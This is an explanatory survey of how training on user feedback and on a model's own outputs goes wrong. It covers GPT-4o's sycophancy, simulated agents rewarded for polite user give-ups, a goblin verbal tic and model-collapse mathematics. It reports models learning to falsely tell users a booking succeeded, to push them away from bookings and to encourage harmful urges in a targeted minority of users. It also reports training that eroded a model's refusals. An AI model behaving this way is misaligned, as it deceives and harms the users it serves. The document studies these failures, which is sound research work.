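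OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company's "early assessment" was that this and other changes, including those to memory and the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

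Changes that are harmless individually could do damage together. For example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while thumbs score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. The flattering answer then gets the higher total reward once thumbs carry more than 25% of the weight. If thumbs start at 15% and two separate changes each add 7 percentage points, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering one scores higher after both.

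The amount of optimisation also matters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, against a fixed reward, sycophancy increases with optimisation pressure when sycophantic responses are over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring responses. Suppose half of a model's answers are honest and score 0.6, a quarter are agreeable and score 0.9, and a quarter are agreeable but clumsy and score 0.1. Agreeable answers then have a lower average score (0.5) than honest ones. At the optimum for a KL penalty with β = 1, the share of agreeable answers falls from 50% to 49.4%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, it rises to 91%. Testing a lightly trained version could therefore miss the problem.

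Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go by the users' reactions. Because the A/B test was scored by thumbs ratings and usage, it could not be expected to expose a fault in the same kind of signal.

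OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) supports the concern about timing, finding that people often revised their first ratings after acting on a chatbot's answers, especially for accuracy and relevance. An immediate rating may therefore reward fluent writing that turns out to be of little use.

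The GPT-4o case is good evidence of mismeasurement in a real product. It is weaker evidence of a feedback loop, because OpenAI describes a single update that it withdrew within days, rather than a series of versions each trained on user reactions to the previous one.

### Nightly lessons from polite users

The best evidence on long series of updates comes from simulation. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulated "lives" of small Qwen3 models, each lasting from 14 days to a year. The models worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The training combined supervised fine-tuning on those attempts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one, and did not use a policy gradient. Fine-tuning only on accepted attempts resembles a policy gradient with no penalty for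 failure, but these runs also replayed older lessons, so the results are better evidence about the choice of judge than about any particular update rule.

Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. After 14 days of 30 tasks each, the average scores out of 100 on held-out tasks were:

| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
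| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves reached 55 by day 7 and then declined, while those that also received user feedback reached 45 by then before declining. In a separate set of year-long runs, self-judging models that received user feedback peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5, while the one model trained on true outcomes ended at 61. The experiment tests a simple skill, because almost all the models learned was to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out.

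Kongsilp then used a separate, frozen model as the judge and showed it only the user's request and reaction. This worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly. With more realistic users, three of five lives collapsed after the first night because the judge had scored users who politely gave up as successes. In one case, the model bought nothing for a shopper, who thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks.

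An improved judge first checked whether the user's reaction clearly judged the result. It misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but those four had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Nearly all their training examples were real successes, but they got only about two a day, compared with about twenty for models that learned from the true outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

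A judge can classify users' reactions correctly and still reward failures if users don't know what happened. In τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation, the agent changes records in a database that the customer cannot see. About 80% of the attempts that the improved judge accepted were failures for which the customer had sincerely thanked the agent. When the larger model learned from reactions, its success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. It also fell, to 13%, when the model learned only from true successes, so rewarding failures cannot explain the whole decline. Rewarding failures did more harm on airline tasks, where the models trained on reactions ended at 2% and those trained on true outcomes at 35%.

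Across 97 of the 14-day lives in WebShop, the share of failed attempts among a model's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed has only failures to learn from. A drop in the agent's success rate makes the next night's lessons worse, even if the judge remains equally accurate. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, the judge accepted 50% of successful conversations and 6% of failed ones. At those rates, about 65% of the lessons are real successes if the agent succeeds 18% of the time, but only about 20% are if it succeeds 3% of the time.

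The first night gives cleaner evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives in WebShop with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores of 0 to 3. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and it never learned from anything. There were so few lessons that a single wrong one could make up most of a night's training.

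### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Polite users give misleading feedback without any encouragement from the model, but a model can also learn to elicit it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions using KTO, a method that learns from responses labelled good or bad. They repeated the training several times, each time with new conversations from the latest model.

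In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users reacted badly when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging those urges. The initially safe model learned to do so within a few rounds.

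The harmful behaviour emerged even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded it, and the model then directed it at those users while treating the rest normally. Suppose that harmful encouragement earns +1 from 2% of users and −1 from everyone else. A model that gave it to everyone would earn −0.96 on average, so training would discourage it. But the prompt includes information about the user, so the model can learn different response probabilities for different users. Training can make the harmful response more likely for one group and less likely for the other, as long as updates on one group's prompts have a weak enough effect on responses to the other. Because so few users are affected, the change would barely show in average satisfaction or on a general safety test. The trained models scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

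Filtering the log did not reliably prevent this. When another model removed harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but more often nudged users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing in standard safety data improved scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

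Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they call one of their scenarios unrealistic. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that in human conversations, sycophancy by the user and by the model reinforced each other from turn to turn, whereas in simulated conversations, the model became less sycophantic after the simulated user became more so. A simulation could therefore underestimate how far a real conversation escalates, as well as exaggerate how easily people reward harmful advice.

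### Do the users change?

There is now good evidence that talking to a chatbot changes what people want from it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute chat. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

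*Tailored to you* (2026) also followed users over several sessions. In every condition, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and rated it as more competent and useful. They also volunteered more information about themselves, although the study cannot establish whether the closeness caused this. Changes like these would alter the prompts and user reactions in a company's log.

None of these studies trained a model on its participants' reactions, so they cover only half of the loop. To see the other half, let J(π, u) be the average reward that policy π earns from users in state u. After an update and some time, the reward has changed by

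[J(new π, old u) − J(old π, old u)] + [J(new π, new u) − J(new π, old u)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new policy on the same users, and the second is the effect of changes in the users themselves. A short A/B test mainly measures the first, because its users have had little time to change. To measure the second, a company could show the same model to long-standing users and to similar people who had never used it, and compare their reactions. No such test is reported for the production cases above, so it is unknown how much of any rise in user rewards comes from changes in the users.

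Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a deployed system that still receives rewards should keep learning because users and their needs change. Changes caused by the system's own actions are one of the four reasons they give. Their clearest example is Lyft, where each match between a driver and a rider moves a car, which affects later matches. Lyft's continually updated system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened pickup times. Lyft can see where its cars are, but a chatbot company can see only that users have begun to ask more personal questions, and it cannot tell from this whether they are better off.

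### Learning from the next message

A thumbs-down says that something was wrong, while the user's next message often says what. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use that message to score every token of the response before it. They ask the same model how likely each token would have been if it had already seen the user's next message, o, and use the log-ratio as the advantage:

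A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)].

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for YES or NO only, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Given the complaint, the model would still say "YES" but would be much less likely to continue. If the probability of the comma fell from 60% to 3%, its advantage would be log 0.05, or about −3. A single thumbs-down would penalise the correct "YES" as well. If the next message is unrelated, such as an arithmetic question after a draft email, the probabilities barely change and the advantages are close to zero.

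Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 14,000 real conversations, selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark measures. For example, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on the same test but became slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming prompts. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its win rate fell to 18.9%, so the gain came from the users' messages rather than the logged answers, which older models had written. With conversations chosen at random, Qwen3-8B's gains were smaller and its score on the hard prompts fell a little.

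Cursor uses a related method to train a later model, Composer 2.5. One bad tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward, so the training program inserts a hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools. It then updates the model on that turn only, moving the model's probabilities towards what they would have been with the hint.

A message can also contain several kinds of feedback. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into corrections that any valid answer would need, preferences that apply only in some situations, and material the model should not learn from. A corrected fact changes the model's default behaviour, while a request for a kitchen analogy trains a separate component that determines when such a refinement is appropriate. This limits how much one user's preferences affect the responses other users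 receive.

Deciding whether a correction is right is harder. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, point out that the model can't reliably tell whether a surprising correction is valuable knowledge or noise. Their system therefore trains the model directly only on feedback close to what it would have predicted. Suppose half of all feedback is noise, and useful feedback is nine times as likely as noise to match the model's predictions. Only 10% of the matching feedback is then noise. The drawback is that the model learns most directly from users who tell it what it already partly knew. The system uses the remaining feedback to train a separate critic, which suggests revisions without changing the main model's weights.

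Learning from users' messages can also unintentionally weaken safety training. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method does not distinguish harmless users from those who try to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that even well-meaning users can make a model less safe. They trained Qwen3 14B repeatedly on 20 harmful requests that it initially refused or answered safely, while a simulated user praised its refusals. On a separate test, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 31% to as much as 55%, and to 64% in a variant where the model generated its training responses with a general recommendation from the user already in the prompt.

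Praise for refusing can lead to fewer refusals because the advantage formula depends only on how the praise changes the model's token probabilities, and nothing guarantees that praise makes the praised text more likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the training stage with the highest harmfulness scores, so their figures describe the worst point of each run. The effect did not appear with randomly generated harmless requests alone, but it still appeared when they were mixed with harmful ones. Real logs contain both kinds, so a company that trains on them would need to keep checking that its model still refuses harmful requests.

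## Model outputs reused as training text

Developers often turn a model's responses into fine-tuning examples for a later training stage or for another model, as DeepSeek did twice in training R1. Training on an example raises the probability of everything in it, including habits the developers didn't intend to teach.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case in a commercial product is ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The mentions became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that most of them came from users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which added a prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the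 rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI compared responses from its reinforcement learning runs that contained creature words with responses to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

That reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Coupling between responses could produce this pattern. If an update raises the log-probability of "goblin" equally in both settings, it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. For example, an update that doubled a 3% rate with the prompt would also double a 0.04% rate without it.

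OpenAI also searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The company describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some rewarded responses contain creature words, the model produces those words more often, developers fine-tune on its responses, and the next model uses the words even more readily.

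OpenAI measured the reward's preference for the words, their spread to other prompts and their presence in the fine-tuning data. It inferred that the fine-tuning data made the habit worse, but it didn't report a comparison between models trained with and without the examples containing the words, or say how many such examples there were. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, which is consistent with a feedback loop. However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly.

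Fine-tuning on a language model's outputs can spread a verbal habit. In a controlled experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026, *The Persona Hierarchy Model*) had a language model answer ordinary questions while always including the word "Goblin", then fine-tuned small models on the answers. When the examples included the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of its responses with that prompt and 39.4% with other prompts. With a more distinctive "playful mentor" prompt, the word appeared mostly in responses with that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than with other prompts.

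Reused outputs can also limit the spread. When Zhao and colleagues mixed in responses that the original model had written without a system prompt, the rate of goblins with other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0%. A KL penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour without a system prompt worked almost as well.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered out training data that contained them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. The habit remains in its weights, so the company added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

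A few tests can miss such a habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, saw the rise in its traffic, but that ten attempts to start a conversation about fantasy with GPT-5.5 produced no goblins. If 5% of such responses mentioned a goblin, a sample of ten would contain no mention about 60% of the time.

### Random loss without a reward

Reuse can change a model even if no reward or filter favours any response. Suppose that a model gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise. A developer draws N samples and fits the next model to them exactly, so its probability of giving A, written p′, is the share of samples that were A. Then

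E[p′] = p and Var(p′) = p(1 − p)/N.

The average probability stays the same, but variety does not. A simple measure of variety is p(1 − p), which is largest for an even split and zero when one answer is certain. Because E[p′²] equals p² plus the variance,

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/N = (1 − 1/N) p(1 − p).

Expected variety is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N in each generation. It halves in about 69 generations when N = 100 and in about 6,900 when N = 10,000.

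Riis (2026) shows in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that this process is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, which biologists use to study random changes in gene frequencies. The introductory text *Population genetics* (2024) gives the same half-time, 2N log 2 generations for a population with 2N copies of a gene.

Eventually all the samples are the same, and the model can no longer change. If p starts at 0.3, 30% of runs end with a model that always gives A, and 70% with one that never does. The average of p over all runs is still 0.3, although no single run has any variety left. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that collapse should be judged by what happens in a single run, since developers of large models don't have the resources to average over many runs.

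Rare answers are the most likely to drop out of the training text. An answer with probability p has a (1 − p)^N chance of not appearing in any of N samples. For p = 1% and N = 100, that chance is 37%.

This is the same kind of random movement as under a constant reward, where the expected gradient is zero. A reward or filter that favors one answer also changes the average share of each answer. If a filter accepts A 10% more often than B, A's odds grow by a factor of about 1.1 per generation. A's share then rises from 30% to 50% after nine generations and 99.7% after 69. Larger samples slow the random loss of answers but don't weaken the filter's effect.

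Repeating a run can help distinguish a preference from random loss of answers. If the preference is strong enough, the same answer dominates in almost every run, while random loss leaves different answers dominant in different runs. The goblin habit looks like the result of a preference, because the reward favoured the same words in most of the audited datasets.

### When the samples are not independent

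The half-time of 69 generations assumes independent samples, but a common software setting can make them dependent. The serving program vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A seed number determines these draws. If a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every request gets the same draws at the same position, so vLLM tends to pick the same tokens in unrelated texts. Reusing the seed in the next generation favours those tokens again, after training has already made them more likely.

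Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, tested this with models that continued passages from Wikipedia. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the base model on 2,100 continuations by the previous model, so only text passed between generations. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations:

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
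| Shared by all requests, same in every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Shared by all requests, new in every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Separate for each request, same in every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Separate for each request, new in every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The rapid loss occurred only when draws were both shared and repeated, and it had a lasting effect on the weights. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed again, 46% of the smaller model's texts still contained the phrase that had filled every text under the shared seed.

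With separate seeds, five of the eight models tested drifted only slowly. The other three became incoherent within three generations, but nearly all their four-word sequences were still unique, so a measure of repetition can't detect this kind of failure.

Liu and Han found signs of the same seeding problem in the published data from an earlier collapse experiment with Gemma-2-27B. In one iteration, three-quarters of the rows were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han don't establish how much this duplication affected the results, but it is a reason to check the sampling code before attributing a rapid collapse to reuse itself.

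### The argument for model collapse

The fear that reuse will ruin future models became widely known through a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a process in which generated data degrades each new generation of models. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data. The simplest version of their argument has three premises:

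1. Each model's outputs replace the data used to train it.
2. Every sample is finite, so some rare cases are missing by chance.
3. Nothing new enters from outside.

If all three hold, a case that goes missing once can never return, and all outputs eventually become the same. Shumailov and colleagues add that limited model flexibility and imperfect training introduce further errors, including outputs that the original data would never have contained.

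Their language-model experiment produced a milder result. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model, on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages from that text, and trained the next model on the continuations. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that the models' perplexity on real text (a measure of how poorly they predict it) rose at first, then fell to a plateau 12.5–50% above the first model's. When each new model also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

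The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of finite samples. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. Beam search favours common text however many continuations the models generate.

### Keeping the old data

The easiest premise to avoid is that outputs replace earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that test error grew when each generation's outputs replaced the previous data. When the outputs were added to the original data and kept, the error stayed below a fixed limit regardless of the number of generations. Their proof covers a simple linear model, and their experiments covered several kinds and sizes of model.

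The two-answer example shows why accumulation helps so much. Suppose a pool starts with N real texts and each generation adds N generated ones. When the pool reaches k times its original size, the new texts make up 1/k of it, and their random error reduces the expected variety by a fraction 1/(Nk²). Since ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 0.645, these fractions add up to about 0.645/N over an unlimited number of generations. With N = 100, the pool therefore loses less than 0.7% of its expected variety, even though the share of real text approaches zero. Under replacement, it loses half in 69 generations.

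Researchers still disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. Part of the disagreement is over what the term means, as Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. For example, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, but another group disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

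A limit on average error also doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of them to disappear from future models, but say it is unclear how many and how fast. The problem is harder for developers who can't train on everything they have collected. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) studies models trained on fixed amounts of new real data and the previous model's outputs. It uses measurements from one generation to estimate the risk of later failure.

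### How quickly finite samples lose rare cases

Finite samples lose rare cases, but the practical danger depends on how quickly this happens. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected time until all outputs are identical grows in proportion to the sample size. They calculate that, with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of such a collapse.

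This is a good argument against total collapse, but it gives little reason to expect rare text to survive. A fact that appears on average once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next one, whether the dataset has a thousand entries or a trillion. A single measure of variety can also miss uneven losses. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) reports that self-training amplified surface markers while deeper syntactic structure disappeared.

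### Filtering and outside verification

Most developers filter generated text before they reuse it, and a good filter adds information from outside the model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse a linear model that is repeatedly trained on those of its own outputs that a verifier accepts. Without a verifier, each generation's estimate is the previous one plus zero-mean noise. With one, the distance between the estimate and the value implied by the verifier's knowledge shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round.

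An imperfect verifier can therefore help at first and do harm later. Suppose the true value is 0, the model starts at 1, and the verifier is centred on −0.3. If each round removes a fifth of the model's remaining distance to −0.3, after seven rounds the model has just passed the true value and is only 0.03 away from it. Further rounds then increase the error towards 0.3. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same value.

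Yi and colleagues tested the idea on news summaries with the small language model SmolLM2-135M. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the next round trained on the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The filtered model improved and then levelled off. A model trained without the filter stayed around its starting score and didn't collapse. The verifier had a human-written summary of every article, so it could give more help than most filters can.

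*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) summarises other experiments in which verified synthetic data was much better than unverified data, and in some settings better than a full human-written dataset.

Filtering helps only if it applies a standard that the model doesn't already meet. Riis proves for simple word-sequence models that if text is published only because it is typical, it converges to a state with no structure beyond what a short context can predict. Rules that reward correctness or quality can preserve deeper structure. But publishing only finished successes may remove the failed attempts and intermediate steps that a later model needs to learn how to search for a solution.

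The effect of training on generated text also depends on where the text comes from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model trained entirely on synthetic data doesn't collapse if the data comes from a stable source, but it collapses if errors can reach it from models with no stable source of their own.

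### Policy-gradient training with an external checker

A policy-gradient run that draws new samples and scores them with an external checker only partly meets the conditions for model collapse. New responses replace old ones, because the program discards each batch after training on it. But the weights carry over, and each update usually moves the model only slightly. If every update moved the model's probabilities 1% of the way towards the shares in a batch of 1,000 samples, random loss would take about 7 million updates to halve the expected variety, according to Riis's formula for partial replacement.

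Each batch is also finite, so it will often miss a rare correct answer. The model still gives that answer some probability, so it can appear in a later batch. Reward-driven narrowing is a greater risk to it than random loss.

A checker that compares a model's answers with known results adds information the model did not already have, so the premise that nothing new enters clearly fails. If the model solves a problem half the time, each pass-or-fail verdict supplies one bit of information. At a success rate of 99%, a verdict supplies about 0.08 bits on average, and if the model always succeeds or always fails, it supplies none. A majority vote among the model's own answers adds no information from outside the model.

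A checker adds information only about what it checks. A program that marks mathematics gives a correct solution full credit whether or not the solution mentions goblins. If another reward has led the model to mention goblins often, fine-tuning the next model on the accepted solutions will teach it to mention goblins as well as to do the mathematics.
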